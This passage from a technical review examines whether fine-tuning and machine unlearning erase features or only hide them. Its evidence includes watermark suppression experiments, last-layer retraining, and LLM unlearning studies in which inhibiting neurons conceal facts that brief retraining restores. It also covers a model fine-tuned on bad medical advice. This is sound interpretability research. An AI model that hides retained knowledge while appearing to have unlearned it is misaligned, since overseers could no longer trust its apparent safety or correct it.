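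| Smooth output function | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

With directions the network had learned itself, restoring the bias recovered less than half of the lost AUROC. Restoring B's decoder weights as well brought back the original output exactly, because the encoder had not changed. In the models with an extra layer between the encoder and decoder, restoring both the bias and the decoder weights raised AUROC to only 0.688, because suppression had also changed that layer.

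The smooth function, GELU, does not cut off negative sums completely. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output to about a twentieth, from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output distinguished inputs with and without B as well as before. The penalty helps explain this, because for a fixed encoder and the original output function, the best solution is to divide B's output by 17, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs. Relevance can therefore fall by 94 percent with no loss of information, even at the output that the map explains.

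### What happens when the encoder can change

Freezing the encoder guarantees that B stays encoded, so Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression with a trainable encoder. When the encoder learned as fast as the decoder, the length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left the AUROC at 0.501. A linear probe on the hidden state also fell almost to chance.

To find the cause, they took the 30 models in which they had already suppressed B with a fixed encoder, made the encoder trainable, and trained three copies of each model. The first copy learned only to reconstruct the other 15 features, from inputs that included B as usual. The second had the same task, but with B always set to zero. The third trained only on B's own output. The table compares these copies with the fully trainable models, using a linear probe and a more flexible probe built from decision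 trees.

| Model | Length of B's direction | Linear probe (AUROC) | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, encoder fixed | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Suppressed, encoder trainable | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Other outputs trained, B in the inputs | 0.003 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs trained, B set to zero | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
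| Only B's output trained | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B, even though nothing penalised B's own output. Training on the penalised output alone hardly weakened it. The likely reason is that B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared hidden state acted as noise in their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues derive the cost of this noise under simplifying assumptions. If $v$ is B's direction, $\sigma_B^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of outputs, the error on the other features is

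$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

where $H$ measures how strongly each direction of the hidden state affects the other outputs. Training shrinks the parts of $v$ that disturb those outputs and leaves alone any part that does not.

The formula suggests why an artifact might survive fine-tuning more easily in a classifier than in this autoencoder. The autoencoder's 15 outputs depend on only four hidden numbers, so B almost inevitably disturbs them. A layer with 512 activations that feeds two logits directly has at least 510 independent directions that affect neither logit. A watermark encoded along those directions would not raise the loss, so fine-tuning would not tend to remove it. Fine-tuning with A-ClArC may therefore move a watermark into such a direction instead of removing it.

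Even the weakened B was still encoded. The linear probe was near chance, but the tree probe reached 0.72 and fell to chance only when the researchers added noise of about 10 percent of the hidden state's original size. The remaining signal was therefore fragile, and a network whose activations vary for other reasons might not be able to use it.

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The inputs are artificial, B is a known input rather than something the network has to recognise, such as a watermark, and the derivation assumes that B is independent of the other features. Restoring the bias requires a copy of the earlier network, so it is a way to study suppression but not a general way to reverse it. They also raised a bias in a small transformer, but the arithmetic guaranteed the resulting increase in probability, so the increase did not show that the network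 could recognise B again.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a realistic version of case B. Kirichenko and colleagues, who call the method deep feature reweighting, found that retraining on held-out images worked significantly better than reusing the training set, and that the method could reduce an ImageNet network's reliance on backgrounds and textures in minutes on one GPU. They also report that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-input example is therefore less artificial than it looks, since its logit adds up in the same way.

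Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined what the new last layer does. They used Waterbirds and a set of skin lesion photographs in which nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 64 to 86 percent, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 percent.

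Of the new weights, 96 percent were exactly zero for the skin lesions and 65 percent for Waterbirds. Le and colleagues compare this to pruning, which means deleting weights that a network can do without. They found that some of the neurons that retraining had switched off responded mainly to the patch. Some of the neurons it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Class activation maps, which use the last layer's weights to show which areas support a class, still marked the patch in some of the images after retraining.

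A zero weight does not prove that a neuron carried the unwanted feature, because deep feature reweighting penalises large weights, and this penalty can set many weights to zero simply because their neurons are redundant. The 2023 study's evidence about particular neurons also came from a few examples.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, gave every neuron in the layer before the readout a spurious score. They computed a Grad-CAM map for each neuron, kept the most strongly highlighted area and measured the fraction of that area on the patch or background, averaged over 50 training images. If retraining mainly removed neurons that carry the unwanted feature, the average score of the neurons still in use should have fallen.

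| Network and dataset | Correction | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | Last layer retrained | 37 → 71 | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | PruSC | 37 → 73 | 0.40 → 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | Last layer retrained | 46 → 82 | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | Last layer retrained | 16 → 76 | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | Last layer retrained | 66 → 86 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

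The score hardly changed, although retraining had set between 37 and 89 percent of the weights to zero. The method resembles pruning in that it discards many neurons, but the ones it keeps respond to the unwanted feature about as much as the ones it drops. Le and colleagues conclude that the method works by combining neurons differently and does not eliminate the learned feature.

Two neurons are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose one responds to the object plus the watermark and the other to the watermark alone. A readout with weights of 1 and −1 then gives

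$$(\text{object} + \text{watermark}) - \text{watermark} = \text{object}$$

Both neurons encode the watermark and have non-zero weights, but the output doesn't depend on it. For a watermarked horse, the basic LRP rule assigns the watermark +1 through one neuron and −1 through the other, so its pixels get zero relevance. A rule that counts only positive contributions ignores the second neuron and splits the logit equally between object and watermark, so a fully corrected model would look only half corrected.

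PruSC, the other correction in the table, learns which weights to delete throughout the network. It removed 48 percent of all the weights, and the average spurious score fell by more than half. Its worst-group accuracy was almost the same as that of last-layer retraining, 73 against 71 percent, so accuracy did not reveal that PruSC had mostly dropped the patch neurons while last-layer retraining kept using them. The spurious score is also limited, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and where a neuron responds is only an indirect sign of the information it carries.

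Deleting the parts of a network that detect a feature can also lower its accuracy. In another experiment, Le and colleagues searched the trained network for a smaller network that did not have to recognise benign lesions with patches. The smaller network treated lesions with and without a patch almost alike, which suggests that the search had removed the parts that detect patches. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to about 49 percent, so some of those parts had apparently also helped to recognise cancer.

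A feature can also be missing from the last layer but present in earlier ones. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training a new classifier on features selected from all the layers. Those attributes were useful, but an artifact could survive in the earlier layers too. A probe of the last hidden layer would miss it, and anyone who later reused the earlier layers for another task could bring it back.

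### Checking the activations directly

If neither accuracy nor relevance can show whether a feature is still encoded, a verifier can compare activations. The restoration test in *Suppression or Deletion* used sparse autoencoders to split activations into more interpretable components. The paper recommends that unlearning methods act directly on intermediate layers and that evaluations include such internal checks.

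Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built a verifier that needs no access to the weights. It runs the same images through the original and modified networks and compares their activations in four stages:

- Activation: whether the same units are active, and whether the same ones are the most active.
- Displacement: how far the direction of the whole activation vector has turned, measured as one minus the cosine similarity.
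- Neighbourhood: whether the image's nearest neighbours among a set of reference images are still the same.
- Manifold support: whether the image has become less close to reference images of its own class, relative to how close those images are to one another.

Any further training changes activations, so the verifier compares the images that the network was supposed to forget with a control group of equal size that it was supposed to keep. It computes the four measures for each group and takes the differences. It then shuffles the images between the groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The network passes if at least two of the four effects exceed the threshold from the shuffled groups.

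Zhou and colleagues tested requests to forget an entire class (or one person in a set of faces) and requests to forget a tenth of the training images. They used three image datasets and six unlearning methods, including retraining from scratch. On average, the verifier correctly accepted 98.9 percent of the networks that had unlearned a class and 94.9 percent of those that had unlearned individual images. In one set of tests, removing the retained images as a control lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 84.2 percent for classes and from 95.7 to 77.4 percent for individual images. The verifier also rejected nearly all networks that had only been trained further, including most of those fine-tuned on the images meant to be forgotten, with their correct labels.

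These figures measure whether the verifier can detect that somebody ran an unlearning procedure, not how much information remained afterwards. The verifier accepted 98 to 99 percent of the networks that had unlearned a class through approximate methods, although the restoration test recovered information after most of those methods. A network could therefore pass the verifier's test even if the procedure only reweighted the feature.

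The experiments also did not cover removing a feature from images that the network should still classify. Researchers could adapt the verifier to watermarks by comparing the same pictures with and without the watermark. In case B, no hidden activation changes, so all four measures would be zero, correctly indicating no internal change. In case A, the activations for a watermarked horse go from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a displacement of 0.29, while those for a plain horse stay the same. The verifier's measures could therefore distinguish two networks whose input maps are identical.

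But the watermark can still be present when the displacement is large. If fine-tuning changed the weight into the watermark's hidden unit from 1 to −1, and the unit could take negative values, the activations would become (1, −1). The displacement would be 1, more than three times as large as in case A, but a probe could still detect the watermark every time.

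## Can attribution changes tell erasing from hiding in language models?

A language model that has stopped stating a fact may have lost it or may only have learned not to state it. Attribution maps of the question cannot show which, just as identical maps could not distinguish the two corrected networks in the previous section. Researchers have therefore also scored the neurons inside language models and compared the scores before and after fine-tuning.

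### Relevance for text

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers and outputs a logit for every possible next token. An attribution method explains one of these logits by scoring each number in the prompt's vectors. Adding up the scores within each vector gives one score per token. The epoch-by-epoch drift measure described earlier used scores of this kind.

Most language models are transformers, and LRP needs extra rules for their attention layers. In these layers, each token $j$ collects information from other tokens:

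$$O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is a value vector computed from token $i$, and the attention weight $A_{ji}$ sets how much of it token $j$ receives. The layer computes these weights by comparing a query vector for token $j$ with a key vector for each token $i$, then applying a softmax so that they add up to 1. In the layers described so far, one factor of every product was a learned weight, which receives no relevance. Here both $A_{ji}$ and $V_i$ depend on the prompt, so a rule has to divide the relevance between them.

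*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. Normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, pass their relevance on unchanged. The softmax step absorbs some relevance because softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and the rule does not assign this default output to any token. As with the epsilon rule, the difference between two maps may therefore not equal the change in the logit.

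To test the rules, Achtibat and colleagues replaced a prompt's tokens one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. On film reviews with LLaMA 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50, integrated gradients 1.23, and the input multiplied by its gradient only 0.12.

Dividing relevance equally makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if a network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first, although the output is 24 either way. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the order of operations, so this flaw should not by itself create a difference between two maps.

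Even with equal division, the scores may not show which factor changed. If fine-tuning halves the first number, the scores in the first network fall to 3, 3 and 6. Halving the last number instead gives the same scores. In an attention layer, a value vector that carries a fact could therefore lose half its relevance without changing, if the attention weight on it halves.

CP-LRP, an older variant, holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. You et al. found that in BERT, a small language model, CP-LRP's scores matched the effect of deleting single tokens better than AttnLRP's did. However, AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens in order of relevance. Because CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance, it cannot show whether fine-tuning has hidden a fact by changing them.

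*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* describes LXT, the current software for AttnLRP. LXT supports several model families, including LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2. According to its documentation, attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token, and contrastive explanations, which explain one output relative to another, are recommended for GPT-2. The faster of LXT's two versions changes how the model computes gradients and then multiplies each activation by its gradient, a technique from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). LRP is patented, and the licence allows free use only for personal and scientific purposes.

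The same backward pass also gives relevance for every layer. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* traces the prediction "dogs" in a sentence about cats and dogs. Parts of both animal words have relevance in the first layers, while in later layers the model uses only the last token. The marker that opens the text has negative relevance there, meaning it lowers the logit for "dogs". The example code scales each layer by its own largest score, so researchers would have to skip that step before subtracting the traces of two models.

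### Lost support and new opposition

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used neuron scores to examine methods that make language models forget facts. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, the score of neuron $i$ at token $k$ is its activation multiplied by the gradient of that probability:

$$A_{i,k} = h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

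A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it opposes it. Each neuron has a score for every token, so Yang and colleagues keep the highest score as its positive influence and the lowest as its negative influence. They then average the changes over the $n$ facts that the model should forget:

$$D_i^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \Big(\max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{orig}} - \max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{mod}}\Big), \qquad D_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \Big(\min_k A_{i,k}^{\text{orig}} - \min_k A_{i,k}^{\text{mod}}\Big)$$

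The positive influence variation $D_i^+$ measures how much the neuron's positive influence has fallen, and the negative influence variation $D_i^-$ measures how much its negative influence has grown. If either value is below zero, it is set to zero.

Contributions to a logit are summed, so a model can hide a fact by adding negative contributions that offset the positive ones. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 and a readout weight of 3, so it contributes 3 to the answer's logit. Training that only rewards a lower probability for the answer can either weaken this neuron or leave it unchanged and make another neuron contribute −3. The table applies the same measures to logit contributions.

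| Change to the model | Fact neuron's activation | Its contribution | Inhibiting neuron's contribution | Lost support | New opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inhibiting neuron added | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fact neuron's readout weight set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Weights into the fact neuron set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All three changes lower the logit by 3. If both neurons respond to the same token, an input map could be blank in each case, because +3 and −3 cancel. Neuron scores partly resolve this ambiguity by showing the inhibiting neuron. However, they can't distinguish the last two rows, and the model still encodes the fact in one of them. As with the two corrected watermark networks, a loss of support can result from reweighting a feature as well as from removing it.

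Yang and colleagues applied widely used unlearning methods to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. With most of these methods, the neurons that changed most showed a larger increase in opposition to the targeted knowledge than loss of support for it. Yang and colleagues call the inhibiting neurons "spurious unlearning neurons". They emerged mainly in the attention queries and keys, where they can cut the connections between tokens.

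### When a change in probability looks like a change in neurons

The scores also depend on the answer's probability, $P$, which unlearning is meant to change. With two possible answers, the gradient of $P$ equals $P(1-P)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is 50 percent and close to zero when the model is almost certain of either answer.

Suppose two neurons contribute +4 and −1 to the logit difference, and fine-tuning lowers only a constant elsewhere in the model. Both neurons keep their activations and weights.

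| Constant | Answer's probability | Supporting neuron's score | Opposing neuron's score | Lost support | New opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 95% | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 50% | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −9 | 0.2% | 0.01 | −0.00 | 0.17 | 0 |

The second row looks like hiding and the third like erasing, although neither neuron has changed. Yang and colleagues noticed that positive scores also grew after one of the methods, which they interpret as competition between supporting and opposing neurons. A larger gradient could have contributed to the growth in both positive and negative scores. Scores computed from the logit difference would avoid the problem in this example.

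A different test on the same model gives better evidence that the facts remained. Yang and colleagues applied the model's output layer directly to the activations of earlier layers and checked whether the correct answer or a random wrong one scored higher. After unlearning with gradient difference, a method described below, the correct answer scored higher only about 20 percent of the time in layers 18 to 27. In a model without the facts, it should score higher about 50 percent of the time. Choosing the lower-scoring answer would have been right about 80 percent of the time, so these layers still encoded which answer was correct.

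### Penalising the growth of opposition

Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning objective:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in N}\big(A_i^{t-1} - A_i^{t}\big)^2$$

$N$ contains the elements with negative scores, and $t$ counts training steps. The method scores weights instead of neurons to save computation. The penalty discourages the model from building up opposition to the answer, so lowering the answer's probability requires weakening the support for it.

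The penalty is meant to keep negative scores at their original level, but it compares each score only with its value at the previous step. A change of 1 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread evenly over 100 steps adds a total of 0.01. The penalty therefore slows the growth of opposition but doesn't prevent it.

After SSIUU, support fell in many parts of the model and opposition grew little. After gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. This is weak evidence for SSIUU, because SSIUU's training directly penalised changes in negative scores. The output-layer test is more independent. In that test, SSIUU brought the correct answer's success rate to about 50 percent, although a different probe might still have found the facts.

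### What brief retraining brought back

Yang and colleagues also retrained the models briefly, either on a small part of the forgotten facts or on unrelated instructions, and tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. This avoids a weakness of the relearning tests described earlier, in which a network could learn the feature from scratch from the examples.

They used Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 3 billion parameters, and FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities. They compared SSIUU with six other methods:

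- Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the facts to be forgotten.
- Gradient difference does the same but also trains the model on facts it should keep.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) only makes the correct answer less preferred.
- RMU randomises hidden activations for the facts to be forgotten.
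- KLUE updates only a small set of neurons that it links to those facts.

The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model answered correctly after retraining.

| Method | Llama, few facts | Llama, more facts | Llama, unrelated data | Qwen, few facts | Qwen, more facts | Qwen, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
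| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| KLUE | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

Yang and colleagues counted only the questions that each model had answered wrongly after unlearning, so every model started at zero. The questions have three options, so a model that guessed at random after retraining would get about 33 percent right. Scores far above that, such as 68.4 percent after gradient ascent, are good evidence that facts had remained in the model, but lower scores could come from guessing.

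Comparing the scores with chance weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion that unrelated retraining restored knowledge in most of the unlearned models. After that retraining, none of the Llama models scores above chance. Of the Qwen models, the one unlearned with gradient ascent scores clearly above chance, and the one unlearned with DPO scores only slightly above it.

SSIUU had the lowest score in every column, and Llama still answered 84.7 percent of questions about other facts correctly, compared with 89.2 percent before unlearning. But the forgotten set contains about 33 questions, so one question changes a score by at least 3 points, which is about the size of SSIUU's lead over NPO in Llama. Low scores also do not prove that a fact is gone, because an inhibiting neuron that survives retraining would produce them too.

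A second dataset, TOFU, contains questions about invented authors, so the researchers first had to teach Llama the answers. They scored its responses from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct text. The score was 90.4 before unlearning and between 14 and 20 afterwards. Retraining on a few of the forgotten answers raised it to 31.8 for the model unlearned with SSIUU, 45.4 for gradient difference and 87.4 for DPO.

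The almost complete recovery after DPO fits its use here to train refusals. A refusal can block many facts at once, so a few examples of answering normally may be enough to unblock the rest. The question of whether training erases or hides a feature has also come up for toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), an early case study of DPO, found that DPO bypassed the model's toxic directions without deleting them. Later research has revised its account of how this happens.

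### "Headache" and "mild"

Ciaperoni and colleagues compared attributions for a model that had learned a harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters on bad medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0 percent of 93 urgent cases, and the model trained on bad advice did so in 10.8 percent. A placebo model, fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice, did so in 36.6 percent, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate.

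They then computed integrated gradients from the words of a prompt to the generated answer and subtracted the original model's scores from the modified model's. "Headache" had the highest score in the modified model, but the difference between the models was largest for "mild". For example, if "headache" rises from 5 to 6 and "mild" from 1 to 4, "headache" still has the highest score, but "mild" accounts for most of the change. The large difference for "mild" fits a model that has learned to play down symptoms.

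The word "mild" also came first in repeated fine-tuning runs with three seeds, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. But the published example covers only one prompt, and the attribution analysis does not include the placebo model. Ordinary medical fine-tuning might also have made "mild" more important. If each model's scores explain its own answer, the subtraction compares evidence for two different texts, like comparing a map for "horse" with one for "car".

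Ciaperoni and colleagues call such differences primarily correlational and propose ten standards for explaining a change between models. Researchers should compare the models under the same conditions, locate the change in particular components, and focus on differences that accompany the change in behaviour. They should check that the result holds across paraphrases and training seeds and does not appear with a placebo. They should also confirm the cause by experiment and identify something engineers can adjust. The remaining standards are to establish when the change began during training, record the evidence for each claim, and state which claims are correlational and which rest on interventions.

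Another of their experiments shows why the placebo matters. When they added "but it's probably something serious" to medical prompts, the original Llama 3.1 recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model trained on bad advice hardly changed. A placebo trained on creative writing also showed no significant change, so the missing response can't be attributed to the bad advice in particular.

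### From a difference to a cause

Ciaperoni and colleagues compared the hidden activations of the original and modified small Qwen models at each layer to find where the model had changed. The activations differed most at the third-to-last layer.

A similarity score can make such changes look smaller than they are. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four tasks. After training on a reasoning task, activations in a late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 to the original activations. When a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model split the same activations into components, the similarity was only 0.557. Even a cosine of 0.96 allows a substantial change, because the new vector can have a component at right angles to the old one that is 28 percent of its length. But the autoencoder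 was not trained on the modified model, so some of the lower figure may reflect a poor fit.

Ciaperoni and colleagues tested the cause by patching, which means copying activations from one model into another while the second one runs. Copying the original model's activations into the third-to-last layer of the modified model raised the urgent-care rate from 10.8 to 22.6 percent. Copying them into the third layer did not raise the rate. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate from 29.0 to 10.8 percent.

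This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the attribution difference, but it doesn't show that the third-to-last layer created the change, because whatever earlier layers computed also passes through that point and only two layers follow. Ciaperoni and colleagues found that the activations in their larger models differed most at the last layer, where they note that patching trivially reproduces the original output.

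Patching also doesn't show whether the modified model could still recommend urgent care, because activations copied from the original model could restore an ability that fine-tuning had completely erased. Achtibat and colleagues' experiment with the language model Phi-1.5 used no outside activations. They used relevance to find one neuron associated with cold places and another associated with sweets. When they switched off the first and amplified the second, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Both neurons were already part of the model, so the change in its answer revealed something about what it encoded.

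Steering provides a similar test after fine-tuning. Ciaperoni and colleagues found a direction in the modified model's activations that separated the two models' answers. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model wrote an answer made its advice safer, without changing weights or copying activations. Subtracting one fixed direction is unlikely to supply medical knowledge, so the result suggests that fine-tuning had hidden at least some of the ability to give good advice. The published evidence for the steering result is mainly example answers. Measuring the urgent-care rate under steering and repeating the test with random directions of the same length would make the evidence much stronger.
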